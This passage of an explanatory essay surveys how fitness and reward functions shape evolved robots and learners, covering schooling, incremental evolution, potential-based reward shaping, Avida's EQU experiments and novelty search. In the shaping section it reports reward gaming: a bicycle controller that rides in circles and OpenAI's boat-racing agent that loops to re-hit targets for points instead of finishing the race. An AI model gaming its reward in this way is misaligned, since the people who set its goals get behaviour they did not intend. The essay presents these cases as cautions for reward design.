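A swarm need not move in one direction, so swarming is still not schooling. In *Evolution of fuzzy animats in a competitive environment*, Demšar looked for the conditions that produce parallel movement. The prey faced up to four hand-designed hunting tactics. Two made it safer to group and two made it safer to scatter. Parallel movement evolved only when the prey faced both kinds of tactic at once. A designer who relies on predators doesn't need to measure schooling, but does need to choose predators that make it worthwhile, and this result suggests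 that the right choice isn't obvious.

Fish can also learn to group without predators. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, artificial fish that trained together on intrinsic rewards, which are similar to curiosity, drew closer over time and formed groups, as young real fish do. They learned this within a lifetime rather than evolving it. The comparison with real fish used the distance between pairs, which shows only that the fish gathered, as the 1996 fish also did.

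### Recorded fish and hand-written flocks

Another way to avoid defining a school is to copy a real one. In *Modelling zebrafish collective behaviours with multilayer perceptrons optimised by evolutionary algorithms* (2018), Cazenille and colleagues evolved neural networks to control simulated zebrafish and scored them by how closely their movements matched recordings of small groups of real fish. They report that evolution produced a better match than supervised learning, which trains a network directly on recorded examples. The designer still has to choose which features of the movement to compare, but the recordings supply the target values. The method therefore can't be used to evolve a behaviour that no animal or machine has ever shown, because there would be nothing to record.

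Reynolds himself tried to evolve flocks in 1993, in an attempt that he now calls "not very successful". Reynolds (2026), in *EvoFlock*, describes a version that works. A genetic algorithm adjusts 15 numbers in a flocking program that he wrote by hand, which takes about two hours on a laptop. The score has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- **Spacing** scores 1 if a boid's nearest neighbour is between 2 and 4 body diameters away, and falls to 0 if it is much closer or farther.
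- **Speed** scores highest between 19 and 21 metres per second.
- **Obstacle avoidance** is the share of steps without a collision, raised to the power of 500. In a test of 100,000 steps, 10 collisions give a score of about 0.95, and 1,000 give less than 0.01.

The program multiplies the three parts of the score. If it added them, a flock with perfect spacing and speed that kept hitting obstacles would still earn two thirds of the maximum. Multiplication prevents this but can create a plateau, because a zero in one part makes the whole score zero, however much the other parts improve. Reynolds therefore raises every zero to 0.01, so the program can still rank flocks that fail completely at one part of the task.

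Here too, the boids flew in parallel without any reward for alignment. But this search was much easier than the one in 1996, because evolution only had to tune a hand-written program that already contained steering rules for flocking. Zaera and colleagues started from neural networks with no such rules.

### Definition, guidance and computing time

The later successes count against the strongest reading of the 1996 result, that schooling is too complex for an explicit fitness function. Ramos and colleagues presented their result as refuting that claim. But their conditions were easier, because their robots moved on a flat surface, had no inertia, and received the average heading of their neighbours directly from a sensor. The same score might not have worked for the 1996 fish, although Ramos and colleagues cite research in which inertia improved flocking.

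They also had far more computing power. One of their 30 runs lasted 6,000 generations, or about 14 million trials of 300 simulated seconds each. On a computer from 1996, a single run would probably have taken months. But more computing time alone might not have been enough for Zaera and colleagues to succeed, because the local version of Reynolds' rules produced fragmented flocks even with the same modern computing power.

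The fish most likely failed to school because Zaera and colleagues had trouble defining the goal, as they said themselves. This supports the claim that a familiar behaviour can be hard to put into a formula. It is weak evidence that ambitious goals in general are hard to define, because it comes from one experiment with unpublished scores. Other researchers also later evolved schooling by changing what they measured or where the score came from. The failure has little bearing on stepping stones, because nothing in the accounts of the experiment suggests that the fish had to pass through low-scoring intermediate forms before they could school.

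A loose definition can also give mixed results. Ramos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Baldassarre and colleagues rewarded four simulated robots for staying close together and moving towards a light. The reward allowed flocking but didn't require it, and flocking evolved in one run out of ten. The other runs produced different strategies.

Group behaviour can fail to evolve even when the goal is easy to define. Pagliuca, Trivisano and Vitanza describe an experiment in which five simulated robots were supposed to learn to walk and to gather. They walked well but never gathered, although gathering was one of the two behaviours the 1996 fish had mastered. The distance between the robots already measures gathering well, so a better definition would not have helped. Pagliuca and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of pursuing both goals at once.

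## Robot controllers that all score zero, and tasks split into steps by hand

The 1996 fish evolved to gather and to scatter, so their scores must have separated some candidates from others. In many robot experiments, the scores fail to do this. Suppose a robot has to find objects, pick them up and carry them to a nest, and its score is the number of objects in the nest when the trial ends. That score defines the goal well. But in a starting population of 100 robots with random connection weights, every robot runs into a wall or spins on the spot. They all score zero, so selection can't favor any of them over the others.

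Researchers in evolutionary robotics, the field that evolves robots and their controllers, call this the bootstrap problem. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) describes such a population as "sub-minimally competent". As with the all-or-nothing lock, equal scores give the search no guidance, and the chance of success grows only in proportion to the number of controllers tested. If one random controller in a million would deliver an object, a search that tests 100 controllers in each of 100 generations has about a 1 percent chance of finding one that does.

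### Easier tasks first

Incremental evolution avoids this problem by having a designer build a series of easier tasks that leads up to the real one. For the lock with 20 switches, random guessing with the all-or-nothing score takes about a million tries on average. If the designer can divide the switches into four banks of five, and fit each bank with a lamp that lights when all five are on, each bank takes about 32 guesses on average and all four take about 128. But the designer has to know which switches belong together, and needs a way to tell when a bank is right while the lock is still shut.

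Gomez and Miikkulainen applied the idea to hunting in *Incremental Evolution of Complex General Behavior* (1997). They evolved neural networks to control a simulated predator that had to catch moving prey. They noted that a direct search for such behavior often settles on mechanical routines, such as moving back and forth, which sometimes work but don't carry over to new situations. So they started with an easier version of the task and made it harder in steps. At each step the program evolved modifications to the best network so far, which restored variety to a population that had become nearly uniform. The staged search produced better and more general hunters than direct evolution did. Settling on a mechanical routine is a milder failure than a population of zeros, because the routine scores above zero, so stages can evidently help with local optima too.

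A designer can make a task easier by changing the robot's surroundings and leaving the score alone. Nelson and colleagues describe an experiment by Nakamura, Ishiguro and Uchikawa, in which a simulated robot with a gripper had to find a peg and drop it outside the arena. The score was the time left on the clock when the robot finished, so a robot that never finished had nothing to show for its efforts. The researchers worked backwards from success:

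1. For 100 generations, each robot started with the peg already in its gripper and only had to carry it out.
2. For the next 400, the peg lay directly in front of the gripper.
3. For the last 100, the robot started at a random place in the arena.

At every stage, the population needed only one new skill to succeed. The best controllers could perform the whole task in simulation. The score contained no information about how to do the task, but the three starting positions did. Whoever chose them knew that a robot would have to be holding a peg at some point on its way to success, and could start a robot in that position.

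Another option is a temporary score. Nelson and Grant evolved teams of robots that searched a maze for the other team's marker. If any controller in the population could win a game, the program scored all of them on wins, draws and losses. If none could, it scored them on how far they had travelled, with deductions for a team that got completely stuck and for commands the motors couldn't carry out. After 450 generations, the best controllers could compete with ones that people had written for the same game. The travel score didn't affect the final ranking, because by then the program was using only game results.

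The Sussex group also trained a real vision-guided robot in stages. Husbands and colleagues first covered one long wall with white paper and started the robot in a far corner. Its score was the sum of its distances from the opposite wall at 20 moments during a trial of about 25 seconds. Each controller had four trials, facing in different directions, and only the worst one counted. Good controllers appeared in fewer than 10 generations. The group then replaced the white wall with a much narrower target and continued evolution from the twelfth generation of an earlier run. Six generations later, the robot could find the target and follow it when it moved, although no trial had required it to follow a moving target. In the last stage, the group hung a paper triangle and a paper rectangle on the wall. Robots gained points for approaching the triangle and lost points near the rectangle. After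 about 15 generations, some robots reliably picked the triangle.

Each generation took an hour and a half, so the three stages needed about 50 hours of robot time. In the evolved solution, the robot turned on the spot until two patches of its camera image differed in brightness, then drove straight ahead. The position of the patches made it lock on to the sloping edge of the triangle, which a rectangle doesn't have, even though none of the scores were defined in terms of edges.

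The researchers also, in effect, performed the first round of selection themselves. The initial population consisted of 30 copies of one random controller, which they had picked by eye because its behaviour looked "vaguely interesting". The stages worked, but the researchers don't report a run that began with the triangle and the rectangle, so the experiment doesn't show that the robot needed them.

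Gomez and Miikkulainen did make such a comparison, and their stages helped, but another comparison was inconclusive. Nelson and colleagues report that Nelson and Grant compared a series of increasingly difficult environments with a single one and found no clear advantage for either. They add that the result was too weak statistically to generalize. Stages can help only where direct search fails, and direct search can solve many of the tasks in this literature.

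### Telling failures apart without a list of steps

Mouret and Doncieux tried to avoid the bootstrap problem without specifying the steps. In their task with seven lights, a robot that nearly succeeds gets the same score as one that never moves. But the two behave very differently, and a program can detect this without knowing which is closer to success. If the program rewards robots for behaving unlike the rest of the population, a robot that switches on a new light gets to reproduce, and its descendants can build on that behavior.

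Mouret and Doncieux argue in *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* that scores based only on achieving the task make a search particularly prone to premature convergence. Older methods, such as NEAT's use of species, encouraged variety among the genes or the networks. Mouret and Doncieux instead compare what the robots do, which also avoids the need to measure how far apart two differently shaped networks are. The designer no longer has to specify that light 4 comes before light 5, but still has to choose how to describe behaviour. Listing which lights are on helps because lights matter in this task, while recording only the colour of the floor under the robot would not help.

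A designer who knows some useful intermediate skills can reward them without adding them to the main score. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* recommends giving the search several objectives at once. The program then discards a candidate only if another does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. For the robot that carries objects to a nest, the second objective could be the number of objects it picks up. A robot that picks up three objects and delivers none then beats one that picks up none, so selection can begin before any robot makes a delivery. A robot that picks up one object and delivers it does worse than the first robot on pick-ups but better on deliveries, so the program keeps both. With a weighted sum, the designer would have to decide how many pick-ups are worth one delivery, and a bad choice could eliminate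 the only robot that delivers, which is how the large bonuses in the Royal Road experiments did harm.

### How much of the solution the designer has already written

All these remedies put something into the search that the designer knew beforehand. Nelson and colleagues sort fitness functions by how much, because a robot that learns a task from a less informative score has discovered more of the solution itself. They distinguish seven classes:

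| Class | What the designer supplies | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The correct output for many sample inputs, often recorded from a human driver | Very high |
| Behavioural | Marks for how the robot acts, such as turning when its front sensors detect something | High |
| Functional incremental | A series of scores, from simple abilities to the full task | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | Marks for results mixed with marks for behaviour, such as reaching a light and facing it on the way | Moderate |
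| Environmental incremental | One score and a series of harder surroundings, as in the peg experiment | Moderate |
| Competitive | A contest with other evolving robots | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Only the result, such as the number of objects in the nest | Very low |

The knowledge can be easy to miss. Nelson and colleagues point out that a designer who scores robots by their closeness to a light assumes that closer is better, which may be false in a building full of walls and corridors. The table also leaves out knowledge the designer adds elsewhere, for example by choosing the sensors or the starting positions.

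Behavioural and tailored functions were by far the most common, and researchers arrived at them by trial and error. Most robots learned only to move around, avoid obstacles, go to a particular place, or do two of these at once. The most complex behaviours in the survey combined three or four basic skills, such as finding an object, picking it up, carrying it and putting it down. The field's actual record may be worse, since Nelson and colleagues suspect that most failed attempts were never published.

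Complex behaviour does not seem to depend on detailed instructions. Of the four studies that the survey names as the most complex, three used scores with relatively little built-in knowledge, and one used a score that favoured a known solution. Researchers often wrote elaborate formulas for simple jobs such as homing in on a target. Yet for each of the common tasks, someone had also evolved a working controller for a real robot with a score that contained little or no advice. Nelson and colleagues conclude that many of the reasons given for complex scores are not entirely sound, at least for simple tasks.

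This is good evidence that designers often helped more than they needed to, but weaker evidence that they could do without helping. Many of the successes with aggregate scores involved moving, where even poor controllers can differ in how far they get. A six-legged robot with random leg movements will probably shuffle a little way, and another will shuffle slightly farther, so selection can favor the better one from the first generation. One such robot, scored only on distance, evolved a working gait on a treadmill in 23 generations. Carrying objects to a nest doesn't provide these early differences in score. Nelson and Grant's study, one of the three whose scores included little knowledge of the task, also needed its temporary travel score for populations that couldn't yet win.

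Nelson and colleagues raise two objections to functional incremental scores. First, the designer has to plan the intermediate steps as well as the goal, and there is no guarantee that anyone can do this for a hard task. Second, a search that follows planned steps may produce little more than a tuned version of the designer's own solution. They think complex behaviour will eventually require scoring only the result, which is also the principle behind the outcome rewards that developers now use to train language models.

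The Sussex robot partly answers the objection about novelty. The group knew which *tasks* led up to the triangle, but not which *controllers* would. Anyone might think of moving from a big target to a small one and then to a choice of targets, but not of locking on to a sloping edge with two patches of a camera image. Lehman and Stanley's premise that nobody knows the intermediates in advance is therefore too simple, because a designer may know useful intermediate tasks and leave the search to find candidates that perform them. This takes much less foresight than knowing the controllers, but someone must still be able to break the task down. That is easy for carrying a peg, because people carry things every day and can list the parts. There may be no such list for a machine unlike anything that exists. Later researchers tried to have programs generate the series of tasks automatically, which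 would remove the need for a list.

### Bonuses that pay for the wrong thing

Rewarding intermediate steps also carries the risk that a candidate will collect the rewards without ever finishing the task. *Beyond black-box optimization*, a review of selection in evolutionary robotics, distinguishes pressures that change what counts as a good solution from pressures that only help the search along. A designer who adds a bonus for an intermediate step usually intends only to help the search, but the bonus may change what counts as a good solution.

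The standard example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a single learner adjusts its behaviour during its trials, using a reward it receives after each action, whereas evolutionary search normally scores a whole trial and then selects. Adding rewards for intermediate progress is called reward shaping, a term borrowed from behavioural psychology. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. A beginner who can't yet balance will almost never reach such a distant goal by accident, so a reward only for arriving would have left the learner with the same problem as the robots that all score zero.

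Randløv and Alstrøm therefore also rewarded the controller whenever the bicycle moved closer to the goal, but at first they did not penalise it for moving away. The controller learned to ride in circles, collecting rewards on the half of each circle that approached the goal and riding back on the other half without penalty. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to the goal, but the circling became a well-known warning about this kind of reward.

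Something similar happened when OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. A person would assume the aim is to finish the race, but the program learned to go in circles and hit the same targets each time they reappeared, because this earned more points. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this.

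Nelson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved the bodies and controllers of modular robots and scored them on distance. The researchers anticipated that a robot could gain distance by toppling over, and prevented this by letting each one settle before they started measuring. The right way to measure distance also depends on the environment. In another experiment, a robot had to keep travelling round a closed circuit, and the score was the length of its path. Straight-line distance from the starting point would have been useless there, since a complete lap would have scored zero. In an open room, straight-line distance would be better, because a robot can lengthen its path indefinitely by circling.

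### A bonus that circling cannot exploit

The bicycle's reward was faulty because it paid for approaching the goal and charged nothing for retreating. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are free of this fault. Their rule starts with a function Φ, called the potential, which assigns a number to every state, meaning every situation in which the learner can find itself. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises as the bicycle gets closer. When the learner moves from a state *s* to a state *s*′, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward, a bonus of

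*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reinforcement learning uses to make later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 that arrives after *t* steps is worth γ^*t*.

The effect is easy to see if γ is 1. Suppose the bicycle starts 1,000 metres from the goal and rides in a small circle, so that its distance from the goal changes to 990 metres, then 980, 990 and 1,000 again.

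| Move | Reward for progress only | Bonus from the potential |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m to 990 m | 10 | 10 |
| 990 m to 980 m | 10 | 10 |
| 980 m to 990 m | 0 | −10 |
| 990 m to 1,000 m | 0 | −10 |
| One lap | 20 | 0 |

When only progress is rewarded, riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points plus whatever the goal itself is worth. Circling earns 20 points a lap without end, so if the goal is worth 100 points, the bicycle earns more by circling after 56 laps. With the potential, the bicycle loses as many points moving away from the goal as it gained moving closer, so a lap earns nothing.

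The general proof takes only a few lines. Let the learner pass through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The bonus at step *t* counts for γ^*t* times its size, which is

γ^(*t*+1) Φ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − γ^*t* Φ(*s*ₜ).

When one adds up these terms, the positive part of each cancels the negative part of the next. After *T* steps, only the two ends of the sum remain:

total bonus = γ^*T* Φ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*₀).

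If γ is less than 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. If the trial ends earlier, the designer sets Φ to zero in the final state, whether the bicycle has arrived or fallen over, so the term disappears. Either way, the total bonus is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Every policy, or rule for choosing actions, therefore gains or loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the best policy without the bonus is still the best with it.

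Discounting does not bring back the old loophole, even though a lap of the circle is no longer worth exactly zero. With γ = 0.99, the first lap earns about 39 points, later laps earn less because they are further in the future, and endless circling adds up to 1,000 points. Riding straight to the goal also earns a total bonus of 1,000, and so does standing still for ever. The bonus therefore cancels out of any comparison between them, which depends only on the reward for reaching the goal.

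The same rule works for steps that aren't measured by distance. If a designer gives a robot 1 point each time it picks up a peg, the robot can collect points indefinitely by picking up the peg and dropping it. If Φ is instead 1 while the robot holds the peg and 0 otherwise, then with γ = 1 the robot loses the point when it drops the peg. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals, and they trace some well-known shaping failures to bonuses that don't have this form.

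They also proved that no other form of bonus is safe for every task. Leaving discounting aside, the reason comes from adding up the bonus around loops of states. If the total is positive for some loop, there is a task in which the learner does better by going round that loop than by pursuing the real reward. If the total is negative for some loop, there is a task in which the bonus deters the learner from a loop it ought to follow. If the total is zero for every loop, all routes from one state to another give the same bonus, so the total bonus from a fixed starting state to *s* can serve as Φ(*s*).

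For a single known task, the designer has more freedom to change the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by working out all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies for a given task. A designer who can't analyse the task in that much detail has a reason to stay with potential-based changes.

### Where the potential comes from

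The theorem guarantees that adding a potential doesn't change which behavior is best, but not that it helps the learner find that behavior. A potential that is zero everywhere satisfies the theorem and has no effect. The guarantee also holds for minus the straight-line distance to the goal, both on an open field and in a maze. In a maze, however, that potential may draw the learner into a dead end near the goal, and the learner may take a very long time to find the best route.

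Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a potential acts as a set of first guesses. Many reinforcement learners keep a table of Q-values, which estimate how much reward each action in each state will eventually bring, and correct them with experience. Wiewiora proved that a learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potential already written into its table. Good guesses greatly reduce the experience a learner needs, but it has to unlearn bad ones.

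The ideal potential Φ(*s*) is the largest total reward that any policy can expect from state *s*. With this potential, the ordinary reward and the bonus add up to zero on average for the best action and to less than zero for every worse one, so the learner can tell good actions from bad ones one step at a time and never has to plan. But to write down this potential, the designer must already know how well the best policy would do from every state, which amounts to having solved the task. The potentials people actually write fall somewhere between this one and zero, depending on how much the designer knows.

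The theorem is even less help for evolutionary search. A step-by-step learner benefits from the bonus because it arrives long before the learner reaches the goal. But if an evolutionary program scores candidates by their total reward over a trial, the total bonus is the same for every candidate that starts in the same place. Robots that all scored zero would now all score −Φ(*s*₀), so selection still couldn't distinguish between them. The bonus can rank them only if the designer breaks the theorem's conditions, for instance by stopping each trial after a fixed time without setting the final Φ to zero. With γ = 1, a candidate's bonus then depends only on the potential of the place where it ended. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, this is the ordinary score for closeness, with the same local optima.

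## Digital organisms and the EQU logic function

The Sussex group did not report a comparison of training with and without stages. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) made a similar comparison on a different problem in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They evolved small computer programs that could earn rewards for a difficult calculation and several easier ones, and then removed the rewards for the easier ones.

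The experiments used Avida, a software platform in which programs called digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete for space and computing time. Each organism's genome is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the genome and 35 did nothing. Every population started with 3,600 copies of this ancestor, which filled the available space, so each new organism replaced an existing one. Copying errors changed about one instruction in 400 and occasionally added or deleted one.

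In Avida, organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, and the program doesn't pick parents by score. The researchers still decide what makes an organism fast, because they give extra computing time to organisms that perform logic functions.

### Nine functions and their rewards

The organisms read in strings of 32 binary digits and can combine two strings position by position. NAND gives 0 where both digits are 1, and 1 everywhere else. It is the only logic function among the 26 instructions, so the organisms have to build all the others from it.

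The hardest is EQU, short for "equals", which gives 1 where the two digits match and 0 where they differ. It takes at least five NAND operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs. One way to do it, shown here for the short strings A = 1100 and B = 1010, is:

| Step | Operation | Result | Function performed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A NAND B | 0111 | NAND |
| 2 | A NAND result 1 | 1011 | OR_N (B or not A) |
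| 3 | B NAND result 1 | 1101 | OR_N (A or not B) |
| 4 | result 2 NAND result 3 | 0110 | XOR (A and B differ) |
| 5 | result 4 NAND result 4 | 1001 | EQU |

An organism also needs instructions to fetch the inputs, store the intermediate results and output the answer. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself.

The reward for each function doubles with every additional NAND operation that it requires:

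| Functions | Fewest NAND operations | Computing speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

An organism that performs several functions gets the product of their rewards, so the eight simpler functions together make the organism about a million times faster. An answer with even one wrong digit out of 32 earns no reward. Each function is rewarded only once in an organism's life, so an organism can't collect the same reward repeatedly, as happened with the bicycle.

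### Taking away the smaller rewards

Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations with all nine rewards and 50 with a reward for EQU alone. They also ran ten populations in each of 36 other environments that lacked the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions.

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven others | 124 of 360 (34%) |
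| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

At least one population evolved EQU in each of the 36 environments, so no single function or pair of functions was essential. The drop from 46 to 34 percent may be due to chance. The drop to zero is far too large to be due to chance, although 50 failures can't rule out a true success rate of a few percent.

The EQU-only populations failed even though they tried an average of 21.5 million different genomes, compared with 12.2 million in the populations with all nine rewards. They tried more because their genomes tended to be smaller and they reproduced faster. Both numbers are a tiny fraction of the 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of 50 instructions. Without the smaller rewards, selection did nothing to preserve the parts from which an organism could build EQU.

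When all nine functions were rewarded, the parents of the first organisms to perform EQU could already perform four to eight of the simpler functions. The experiment doesn't show how many rewards are enough for EQU to evolve, because Lenski and colleagues removed either one or two of the rewards for simpler functions or all eight.

### The harmful mutation before EQU

Avida keeps a complete record of ancestry, so the researchers could follow one successful lineage mutation by mutation. They counted a step whenever an offspring on this lineage differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference to it and 18 lowered it, mostly by less than 3 percent.

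Step 110 was much more harmful, destroying the organism's ability to perform NAND and cutting its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this genome, but the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU, while also destroying AND. Going by the rewards alone, the first mutation halved the lineage's speed and the second made it eight times faster, so it ended up four times faster than before either mutation.

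To test whether the harmful mutation was present only by chance when EQU appeared, the researchers reversed it in the first organism that could perform EQU. The organism lost EQU, so the function depended on the mutation. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, they found the same dependence on a harmful mutation that occurred one step before EQU appeared.

Removing any one of 35 instructions from the same organism's 60-instruction genome destroyed EQU. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, so selection favored keeping them before EQU existed.

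Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, found the harmful steps less surprising than they might seem. A mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction *s* lasts about 1/*s* generations before selection removes it. If it arises at rate μ₁, and a second mutation that makes the pair beneficial arises at rate μ₂, such pairs accumulate at a rate of about

μ₁μ₂/*s*.

In Avida, an instruction changes into one particular other instruction about once in 10,000 copies. If the first mutation halves fitness, a population of 3,600 should produce a given pair of mutations about once in 14,000 generations, and each run lasted roughly 16,000 generations. The search on the 100-switch lock rejected every worse copy immediately, so it had to cross its fitness valley in a single jump. A population can cross in two steps if the second mutation comes soon enough. Barton and Zuidema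 thought such a crossing would be unlikely in most real organisms, whose mutation rates are much lower.

### Blocking harmful mutations

Three cases out of 23 don't show whether harmful mutations matter in the long run. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* by running Avida without harmful mutations. Covert's dissertation, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (2010), explains that the program tested each mutated offspring before it entered the population and either undid or replaced any mutation that lowered fitness.

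After about 45,000 generations, the populations without harmful mutations had significantly lower fitness than the ordinary ones. A few still matched the best ordinary populations, so there were routes around the fitness valleys, but most didn't find them.

Covert then looked for the mutations responsible. In 50 ordinary populations, 36 mutations had lowered fitness by more than 1 percent when they appeared, had later become beneficial in combination with others, and had survived to the end. For each one, Covert started 20 new populations from the mutant and 20 from its parent, and blocked any further harmful mutations.

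In one case, the mutation slowed copying and reduced fitness by 9 percent. A later mutation produced EQU and increased fitness eightfold. All 20 populations that started from the organism with the first mutation evolved EQU again, but none of the 20 that started from its parent did. When Covert allowed harmful mutations again, 13 of 20 populations that started from the parent evolved EQU, all through a harmful mutation.

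The populations that started from the mutant reached significantly higher fitness in 11 of the 36 cases, and the parent's populations did so in none. These stepping stones were rare, but some made a large difference. Covert adds that nobody could have predicted which harmful mutations would prove useful. The benefit shrank or disappeared when Covert and colleagues raised or lowered the mutation rate substantially, but not when they introduced recombination. The effect also occurs outside Avida. In *From Bad to Good*, Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) found that harmful mutations often became beneficial as they spread through populations of simulated RNA molecules.

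A designer can sometimes remove a valley by changing the rewards. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) started with an organism that used some of the same instructions for AND and EQU. EQU performance improved most in populations that had lost AND. When the researchers penalised AND, populations could cross what would otherwise have been a valley and get better at EQU. A simpler function that shares instructions with a harder one can therefore also hold it back, and the designer may need to remove a reward that helped at an earlier stage.

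### Did the researchers stack the deck?

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that organisms could build from simpler useful ones. They replied that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires, and that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions were not rewarded.

This is a good reply to the question of whether evolution can build complex features out of useful parts, but it doesn't show how often such parts are available. They were available for EQU, since every intermediate result in the five-step calculation above is itself a rewarded function.

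However, the researchers rewarded every function of one or two inputs except ECHO, which requires no NAND operations, rather than choosing functions because they led to EQU. They also didn't prescribe a route. The successful populations took from 51 to 721 steps, although 16 mutations could in principle have been enough. This is looser help than the peg experiment's fixed series of starting positions. It suggests that a designer who doesn't know the stepping stones can still help by rewarding a broad family of skills that probably includes some of them.

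But this approach requires someone to know a family of suitable intermediate tasks. There are only a few logic functions of two inputs, so the researchers could list them all and work out the difficulty of each by exhaustive search. They could also write a program for EQU themselves. Nobody has a similar list of the skills that lead to, for example, a machine with general intelligence. The experiment shows that rewarding some intermediates was necessary, although no particular one was essential. It gives no reason to think that people can find suitable intermediates for any goal they choose.

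Another criticism is that Avida's rewards are unrealistically large. According to *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, beneficial mutations as powerful as Avida's are extremely rare in nature. When mutations changed fitness by about 20 percent or less, chance largely determined which ones survived. This limits what Avida can show about biology. It matters less to designers, who can make rewards as large as they like, but a small bonus for an intermediate step may have no effect.

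### Natural evolution as a search without a goal

In their 2011 chapter, Lehman and Stanley point out that natural evolution isn't searching for any particular organism, yet it has produced things far more complex than any evolutionary program has. If its goal were reproduction, large, complex organisms would be a step backwards, because they reproduce more slowly than single-celled ones. Lehman and Stanley conclude that innovation may come more from finding new ways of life than from optimising fitness.

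Lehman and Stanley rely partly on biologists who doubt that selection explains the growth of complexity, though they call this view controversial. One of these biologists, Stephen Jay Gould, argued that complexity can increase by drifting away from a minimum, since nothing simpler than a basic cell can survive. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the minimum, and each moves up or down by one unit at random but can't go below it. After 100 moves, the average lineage will be about 8 units above the minimum and the most complex one about 33. After 10,000 moves, these figures will be about 80 and 330, although nothing has favoured complexity. The most common level will still be at the bottom, which fits Gould's observation in *The Pattern of Life's History* (1995) that all life was single-celled for five-sixths of its history.

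Michael Lynch, another of these biologists, makes a related argument about genomes. According to *Organismic complexity is just duct tape*, his model explains their growth mainly by chance.

These arguments explain how organisms or genomes can acquire more parts, but not how the parts come to work together. A genome can get longer by accident, but an eye that forms a sharp image needs many parts that fit each other. Barton and Zuidema call it "vanishingly unlikely" that such a system would arise purely by chance. Gould agreed, saying he knew of no way to build well-adapted structures except by natural selection.

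Selection could have helped produce complex organisms even though they reproduce slowly. Elephants compete with other elephants, not with bacteria. Each change on the way to elephants could have helped the organisms that had it to out-reproduce their rivals at the time, even if elephants breed far more slowly than their distant ancestors did. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* (Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon, 2011) notes that in a standard model of adaptation, complexity is such a disadvantage that it should rarely emerge. But a benefit can outweigh this disadvantage. In Avida, 20 of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU would have been harmful without the reward for EQU.

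One of Gould's examples, the bird's wing, does support Lehman and Stanley on stepping stones. He argued that a bird can't fly with five percent of a wing, so wings must first have served some other purpose. A fitness function for flight would have scored the earliest wings zero. Covert's results also support Lehman and Stanley's claim that strict selection can block innovation, because populations did worse when their fitness could never drop.

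But performance mattered in both examples. The first wings presumably survived because they were useful for something, just as the parts of EQU survived because they earned rewards for simpler functions. Natural selection has no final goal, but at every step it favors whatever helps an organism reproduce under current conditions. The EQU-only populations also competed to reproduce, and without rewards for simpler functions they never reached EQU. This suggests that a search without a final goal still depends on what its environment rewards, though it doesn't refute Lehman and Stanley, since 16,000 generations in a bare environment are hardly comparable to the history of life.

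The comparison with nature also leaves out the failures. Nobody specified in advance what evolution should produce, so there is no record of how often it would have missed a target. Natural evolution is therefore better evidence that an open-ended search can produce remarkable things than that it can produce the particular thing an engineer usually wants. Lehman and Stanley describe this part of their case as inductive, and they developed novelty search partly to test the idea directly.

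## Maze robots and walking robots selected for novelty

Novelty search scores each candidate by how differently it behaves from earlier ones, regardless of how close it is to the objective. Lehman and Stanley reasoned that if nobody knows which intermediate behaviours lead to a distant goal, a search can treat every new behaviour as a possible stepping stone. They tested the method on tasks with clear goals so they could compare it with a search that scored candidates by their closeness to the goal.

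### How the program measures novelty

The designer first chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For the maze robot, Lehman and Stanley used only the coordinates of the place where it stopped. In each generation, the program then:

1. runs each candidate and records its behaviour description;
2. finds the *k* nearest descriptions in the current population and in an archive of past candidates;
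3. averages the distances to those *k* neighbours, which gives the candidate's novelty;
4. adds the candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold;
5. copies the most novel candidates with random changes.

As a formula, the novelty of a candidate *x* is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [*d*(*x*, μ₁) + *d*(*x*, μ₂) + … + *d*(*x*, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours and *d* is the distance between two descriptions.

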